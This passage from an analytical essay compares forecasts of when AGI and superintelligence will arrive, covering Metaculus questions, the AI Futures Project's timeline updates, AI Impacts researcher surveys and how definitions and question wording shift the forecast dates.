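On another question on the list, the median forecast is 28 months from weakly general AI to superintelligence. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Different people answered the two questions, and adding medians is not exact, but the model car requirement could also explain the order, because a superintelligence without good robot hands would fail the general AI test.

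Metaculus users don't expect AGI to raise growth to the usual threshold for "explosive" within five years, either. Their median forecast for world economic growth at that point is 7.4% a year, about a quarter of the 30% that Davidson used, though only 35 people have answered the question. People who choose to forecast AI online are also likely to be unusually interested in it, so their dates for AGI could be earlier than those of equally skilled but less enthusiastic forecasters.

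### The AI Futures Project's dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, three of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, each put their own estimates into a shared model, then adjust its output for what they think it leaves out. Their main milestone is the automated coder, which they treat as reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.

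The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, put both coding automation and superintelligence in 2027. Its authors thought that year the most likely, though people often mistake it for their median at the time. One of them, Eli Lifland, had a median of 2030 for a slightly harder coding milestone.

The table gives their median dates for the automated coder. The brackets show the range each forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the date.

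| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |

Their dates moved later during 2025, then earlier three times in 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the April change mostly to METR's time horizons, which had grown faster than they expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That second change was a judgement rather than a measurement, and on a simple four-month doubling trend it alone moves the forecast about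 six months earlier. Their medians for TED-AI, an AI that matches top human experts at virtually everything, moved about a year and a half earlier.

By August the group preferred a different method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so they extrapolate the amount above 1:

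months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that AI's uplift, the factor by which it speeds up work, is 2 today and needs to reach 20, with the part above 1 doubling every five months. That would take 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. But today's uplift is uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 would push it back to the spring of 2030, but that figure comes from a METR study that probably understated the benefit, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

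Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that extrapolating uplift, time horizons and company revenue gave him similar dates. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the forecasters concede in a footnote that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

### "As fast as is technically feasible"

All these dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* settled on this assumption. Before that, the group's supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention, while some of the forecasters assumed there would be none.

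Suppose a forecaster gives the automated coder a 50% chance of arriving by November 2027 if there is no serious slowdown. They also think a serious slowdown is 40% likely and would reduce the chance of arrival by that date to 10%. Their overall chance is 34% (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1), so their unconditional median is later than November 2027. The assumption of no serious slowdown matters more now than it did in 2025, because the heads of several AI companies have called for a slower pace and OpenAI has already paused some training.

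### The jump in November

On 10 November the group brought its dates forward again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is harder than the automated coder, and Lifland's median for it had been about 2030. The group puts the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

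The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which the forecasters took to mean that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that multiplier by November. The speed-up also surprised others, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

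The group tried several ways of turning the new estimate into a date:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does gives late 2027.
- Extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the model's simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times gives February 2027.

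The last method relies on futures that were very unlikely under the model. The dates became later when the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026. The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on self-reports from one company and its staff, or on a METR report with important parts redacted. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were only 1.3 times, which would remove most of the reason for the November change.

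Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warn that their work may contain errors. Mowshowitz also thinks AI is moving very fast, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam is much more sceptical, and thinks the November forecasts repeat the original scenario's mistake of extrapolating from benchmarks.

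### How earlier forecasts turned out

On AI benchmarks, forecasters have mostly been too slow.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened in July 2025 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
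| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours (all three LEAP groups) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the end of 2025 | 88% (a separate forecasting survey) | 81% |

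The olympiad figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). Most of the others come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd chose which questions to discuss, and he is partly judging his own work, since he wrote the 80,000 Hours article on AGI by 2030 and sits on the LEAP panel. He does report his own failures, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion that will probably turn out too high.

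He gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he and others forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. Steady progress can take a score from 2% to 4% and later from 10% to 20%, but he had expected the later rise to be closer to 10% to 12%.

Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, although mathematicians may need years to confirm it.

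SWE-bench scores rose less than forecasters expected, but Todd points out that most forecasters correctly predicted no large effects on GDP or employment so far. He thinks the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given good predictions.

### Grading *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of real events with their scenario. In February 2026 they estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by August they estimated 70% to 90%. At 65%, an event that the scenario places 20 months after its publication would happen after about 31 months.

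The predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. It predicted that OpenAI's annual revenue would be $18 billion by the end of that year, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. The company reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025 instead of June. According to Todd, the leading company was earning around $65 billion a year by September 2026, instead of the predicted $38 billion. China had not consolidated its AI companies under the state by August, as the scenario had predicted it would.

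The overall percentage depends on how the graders combine the results. Averaging within categories first gave 58% to 66% in February, while counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Progress on time horizons was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's 2025 model but 66% of the pace on its published graph, because the graph contained an error.

The scenario still did well for something so detailed. Its predictions could be checked, and most were off by months rather than decades. But the grades cover the period before AI was supposed to take over AI research. Its boldest claim is that progress then speeds up enormously, and a good forecast of 2025 revenue is little help in judging that. METR's estimate for Anthropic is the first real evidence on this point. If it's right, AI was speeding up progress in November, five months earlier than the scenario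 had predicted, even though most other measures were behind.

### Why the record can't settle the date of AGI

Sarma and colleagues point out that no AGI forecasts have resolved, so nobody can check whether events that forecasters call 50% likely happen half the time. Even the arrival of AGI would provide only one result. If it came in 2035, the LEAP experts would have given it less than a 20% chance of arriving by then. That would count against their forecast but wouldn't prove that they had judged the evidence badly.

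Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with much shorter time horizons. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. The year 2050 is nearly 30 times as far away as the 300-day horizon in that study.

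The six benchmark misses also aren't independent. Most happened over the same 18 months and for the same reason, which was that progress was faster than people expected, so they are closer to one large mistake than to six separate ones. A forecaster who was wrong about FrontierMath could still be right about AGI if mathematics turns out to be unusually easy for AI and management unusually hard.

How much to correct the panel's AGI date for its past errors depends on whether those errors are measured in years or as a share of the predicted wait. AI came close to Todd's 2030 forecast for FrontierMath more than three years early, and taking three years off the LEAP experts' 2050 gives 2047. But the same progress took only about a fifth of the time Todd had allowed in August 2025, and cutting the panel's 24-year wait to a fifth gives about 2031.

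## How much of the gap between forecasts comes from definitions?

Definitions explain a good part of the gap between forecasts, but people would still disagree if they all adopted the same one. Changing the wording of a question can move experts' dates by decades, even when both wordings describe almost the same event. But forecasters who mean nearly the same thing by AGI can still be twenty years apart.

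The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 with almost identical questions.

### One population, two dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023. All had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues, such as the NeurIPS conference. AI Impacts emailed every such researcher whose address it could find, about 20,000 people, and offered $50 for taking part. About 15% replied.

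The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI wouldn't be more likely than others to answer. But AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods notes that researchers who had studied in Asia replied less often than average and expected human-level AI sooner, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

The survey covered two events:

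- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable".

Under both definitions, respondents had to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being eligible for a jury. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so either definition can be met before anyone adopts the machines.

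In the combined forecast, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, based on 1,714 people's answers. Full automation of labour had a 50% chance by 2116, based on 774 people's answers. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer together, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation.

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, and the average for HLMI reaches 50% in 2047. So although 2047 and 2116 are often called medians, neither is the answer of a middle respondent. The average for 2047 would also have been 50% if half the respondents had been certain that HLMI would arrive by then and the other half certain that it wouldn't. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and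 the averaging require judgement calls. The method was the same for both events, though, so it probably isn't the main reason for the 69-year gap.

### Why the 69 years are so strange

An occupation is a bundle of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every job, so full automation of labour should become feasible no later than HLMI. Yet the researchers forecast it 69 years after HLMI.

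*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, explains that different participants answered the two questions, so no participant necessarily contradicted themselves. But because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the two groups should have held similar opinions.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. Their paper and its preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), suggest several possibilities:

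- Only the people forecasting HLMI had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". To account for 69 years, the others would have to think a very long disruption quite likely.
- Respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks.
- Some may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to.
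- The people forecasting full automation had first answered questions about particular jobs.

The explanation about physical work doesn't fit well with the occupations respondents expected to be among the last automated. Their most common choices were computing and mathematics (91 answers) and the sciences (77), ahead of healthcare and management. The adoption explanation is more plausible, because even careful readers mistakenly think the question is about adoption. Sarma and colleagues write in their summary that the 2116 estimate requires economic deployment, which the question explicitly rules out.

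The earlier questions about particular jobs seem the most likely cause of the gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts. Before forecasting full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of a job that would be among the last to become automatable, and estimated when that would happen. Full automation arrives only when the last job becomes automatable, and respondents had just been thinking about such a job. HLMI depends on the last task in the same way, but no question prompted respondents to consider what that task might be.

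If this is right, many people who forecast HLMI were imagining a system that can do nearly everything. But the definition covers every task, including physical ones, as Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *AI Impacts Survey*. The 2047 date would then be closer to when researchers expect AGI in the ordinary sense than to when they expect HLMI as defined. AI Impacts could check this by asking half of the next group that forecasts HLMI to name the hardest task before giving a date.

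Other answers in the survey don't fit together well either. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, but only 24 years to outperform people at every task. This isn't strictly a contradiction, since people haven't solved most of those problems. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own fields had moved towards human-level performance since they began working in them. Extending those rates of progress gives a median of 19 years to reach that level, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation of labour.

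### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues also asked about the same event in two ways. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

People asked to name years gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, by 2040. People asked to name probabilities gave it a 50% chance within 34 years, by 2057. Both groups read identically worded definitions of HLMI, so the 17-year difference comes entirely from how the question was asked.

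For example, a researcher asked to name the year by which HLMI has even odds of arriving might say 2043. If asked instead for the chance of HLMI by 2043, she might say 30% because it sounds cautious. She has learned nothing new between the two answers, and neither is obviously her real opinion. The same effect appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. AI Impacts doesn't know which form of the question is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight, and its 2047 estimate combines both.

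Company leaders usually name a year. Researchers gave earlier dates when asked to name a year, so a leader's date can look more optimistic than the survey's combined date even if the leader and the researchers hold the same beliefs.

The error the Forecasting Research Institute corrected in an earlier report also concerned wording. The average expert thought that 23% of the panellists would say AI progress by 2030 most resembled a "rapid" scenario, but the institute had reported this as a 23% chance of the scenario itself.

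### Earlier dates in four surveys

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and a 50% chance that all occupations will be automated by 2098. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received replies from 2,052 people, and analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

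| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap already appeared in the 2016 survey of 352 researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a forecast of 122 years until full automation, a figure that later data cleaning changed slightly.

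The date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, as language models went from a curiosity to a product that hundreds of millions of people use. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the 2024 date by 56 years. Anyone who quotes a single date from these surveys is therefore choosing a definition, and that choice shifts the date more than eight years of progress in AI did.

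The definitions stayed the same, so they don't explain the change in forecasts over time. Researchers came to expect faster progress, especially in the year after ChatGPT's release, when the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. AI Impacts widened its sample from two venues to six that year, but researchers from the original two gave similar answers to the others.

The December 2024 answers were 21 months old when they were published. They also probably underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. Both are reasons to think a survey of the whole field today would give earlier dates.

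### One abbreviation, three events

Comparing surveys by different groups is riskier, because the groups define "HLMI" differently. In Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, AI only has to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses "HLMI" for two different events. One is "human-level machine intelligence", which exists once machines can collectively do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The tasks come from a US government database of occupations. The other is "high-level machine intelligence", as defined by AI Impacts.

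Suppose that in 2035 machines can do 95% of those tasks better than the median worker but can't install the wiring in a new house. They would probably meet Müller and Bostrom's definition and would certainly meet the 90% definition. They would not meet AI Impacts' definition, because they can't do the wiring. Even if a robot could do it, they would still not meet that definition if an electrician cost less.

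The respondents differ as well. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 170 people answered Müller and Bostrom's survey. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. People who attend AGI conferences probably take AGI more seriously than most AI researchers do. If a chart shows an earlier HLMI date for Müller and Bostrom than for AI Impacts, the reason could be a definition of HLMI that is easier to meet, the difference in respondents, or both.

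### Changing the event and changing the forecaster

We can estimate how much definitions matter by comparing the dates the same forecasters give for different events, then the dates different forecasters give for nearly the same event.

The blogger Scott Alexander's forecasts in *My AI Opinions* show how the date can depend on the definition. He gives a 50% chance that AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034. He separately gives a 50% chance that it will then take less than ten years for AI to actually do half of those jobs. Adding the two medians suggests that AI will be doing half of those jobs around 2044, though adding medians isn't exact.

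The table also uses dates from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, Metaculus and the AI Futures Project.

| What changes | Forecasters | Earlier date | Later date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | AI researchers, 2023 | Every task, 2047 | Every occupation, 2116 | 69 years |
| Event | AI researchers, 2024 | Every task, 2042 | Every occupation, 2098 | 56 years |
| Event | Scott Alexander | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, 2034 | AI does half of them, about 2044 | About 10 years |
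| Event | Metaculus users | Weakly general AI, September 2027 | First general AI, November 2030 | 3 years |
| Form of question | AI researchers, 2023 | HLMI, naming a year, 2040 | HLMI, naming a probability, 2057 | 17 years |
| Forecaster | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Automated coder, November 2027 | Automated coder, January 2030 | 2 years |
| Forecaster | Superforecasters and experts on one panel | AGI, 2047 | AGI, 2050 | 3 years |
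| Forecaster | AI researchers, by where they took their first degree | HLMI, Asia | HLMI, elsewhere | 11 years |
| Forecaster | AI Futures Project and the panel's experts | AI that matches top experts (TED-AI), about the end of 2027 | AGI, 2050 | About 22 years |

The largest gaps, 69 and 56 years, come from changing the event, but they don't show that definitions matter most. Both are between two events that should happen at about the same time, so they are good evidence that researchers' answers are unstable, not that the events are far apart. Without those two rows, changing the event moves the date by 3 to 10 years, and changing the forecaster moves it by 2 to 22. These rows aren't a random sample of forecasts, so the ranges are only a rough guide.

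Forecasters with similar medians can also disagree widely about how uncertain the date is. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median dates for the automated coder are only two years apart, but Kokotajlo's 80% range ends in April 2030 and Lifland's ends in October 2070.

The last row is the most useful for explaining the gap between early and late forecasts. The AI Futures Project's date reflects a roughly even chance of TED-AI before 2028. TED-AI requires more skill than the panel's AGI, because it has to match the very best experts, not just beat 90th-percentile professionals. Yet the AI Futures Project expects TED-AI 22 years earlier than the panel expects AGI.

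The panel's definition is also stricter because it includes a price limit and a vote. Allowing ten years for these would be generous, since that's Alexander's median for AI to take over half of knowledge work, and it would still leave twelve years of the gap. Some of that may be due to timing, because the panel answered in April and May, months before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The rest looks like a real disagreement about whether AI that speeds up its own development will soon become good at everything else.

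### Do people disagree when they share a definition?

Sarma and colleagues claim that people still disagree substantially even when they share definitions and information. They say that people with similar training, who work in the same organisation and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

In a small poll from October 2026, AI researchers gave widely different forecasts for the same definition of AGI. The news outlet Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Another 3.9% thought that nobody could ever build it.

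The definition doesn't state how wide the range of tasks must be, so two researchers could agree about everything that Astra can do and still give different answers. Some respondents may also not have kept to the definition. About 23 said that AGI existed, but only about 20 said that current methods were enough to reach it, so at least a few apparently thought both that AGI already existed and that current methods might not be enough to reach it.

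The researchers' answers about methods also show a disagreement that no definition would remove. Just over half (52.4%) thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 45.6% thought current methods were or might be sufficient. The two groups disagree about how the technology works, and better evidence could change their minds.

Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey knew they disagreed, but may not have known how much. Of the 671 asked, 46% thought their own HLMI date differed moderately from the typical AI researcher's, and 10% thought it differed a lot.

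Agreeing on what AI will be able to do doesn't settle its effects, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* collected forecasts from 69 economists and several other groups under fixed scenarios of AI progress. According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, the economists' median forecast for the share of American adults in the labour force in 2050, now 62.6%, was 59.2% if AI progress was slow and 55% if it was rapid, a difference of about four points. Within the rapid scenario alone, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile ran from 45.5% to 61%. This range describes the economists' uncertainty and doesn't prove that they disagreed with each other, but it means a forecast about jobs would remain very uncertain even if everyone knew how capable AI would be.

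### Is AGI a concept that evidence can't settle?

Aguilera Briones doubts that more evidence about what AI can do will end the argument. He draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who argued that competent people will always disagree about how to apply certain terms in politics, art and morality, because people use them both to describe something and to judge it. Calling a government democratic, for example, partly describes it and partly praises it. Aguilera Briones thinks "general intelligence" is similar, though he doesn't claim that it meets all of Gallie's conditions. His example is the 2023 claim that an early frontier model showed "sparks" of AGI. People mostly agreed about what the model had done but argued about whether it counted as AGI.

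The arguments over Astra fit this view. Greg Brockman and Toby Walsh could draw opposite conclusions from the same test results, and another high benchmark score wouldn't make them agree.

The theory is much less useful for explaining disagreements about a precisely defined event. People can check whether a robot has assembled a model car without deciding whether the robot is intelligent. In the AI Impacts results, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in about a year, which shows that evidence does change forecasts when the wording stays fixed. Evidence can settle whether a system will meet a particular definition of AGI by 2030, though it may never settle which definition is best, because that depends on what people want the word for.

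Two people who disagree about "AGI by 2030" can find out whether they differ over the definition or over the future by forecasting something narrower. For example, each could give the chance that an AI system will succeed at 80% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects by the end of 2029. If both say 60%, they probably mean different things by AGI. If one says 80% and the other 10%, they disagree about the future, and agreeing on a definition won't bring their forecasts much closer.

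### Translating one leader's "AGI by 2030"

Take Demis Hassabis's estimate from January 2026, before he moved to earlier dates: a 50% chance by the end of the decade of a system with every human cognitive ability. Turning this into an answer to the AI Impacts question about HLMI requires four changes:

- The range of tasks grows from cognitive work to everything people do, so the machines must also wire houses and fold laundry.
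- The machines must do each task better than human workers, and more cheaply. Matching people isn't enough.
- Nobody has to have built or sold all the robots, as long as it would be feasible to do so.
- The forecast assumes that scientific activity continues without major disruption.

The requirements for physical work and low cost probably matter most. If Hassabis thought meeting them would take another five years after AGI, his 50% date for HLMI would move from the end of 2030 to the end of 2035. The five years is an invented figure, because he hasn't answered this question. The translated forecast would be: "If science continues without major disruption, there is a 50% chance that by the end of 2035 it will be feasible for machines to do every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people."

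The researchers' date in the December 2024 survey was 2042, so about seven years of the original twelve-year gap would remain. The form of the question could account for those seven years too. In 2023, researchers who named a year gave a date seven years earlier than the combined one. If the same was true in 2024, researchers answering in the form closest to Hassabis's would have said about 2035. The exact match is a coincidence because it depends on the invented five years. Still, it shows that a leader who says 2030 and researchers whose combined date is 2042 need not disagree.

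The result is very different if we compare Hassabis's date with the same researchers' answer about occupations. Machines that can do every task can do every job, so his translated date for full automation of labour would also be 2035 at the latest. The survey's date is 2098, at least 63 years later, and neither robots nor the form of the question can plausibly explain that gap.
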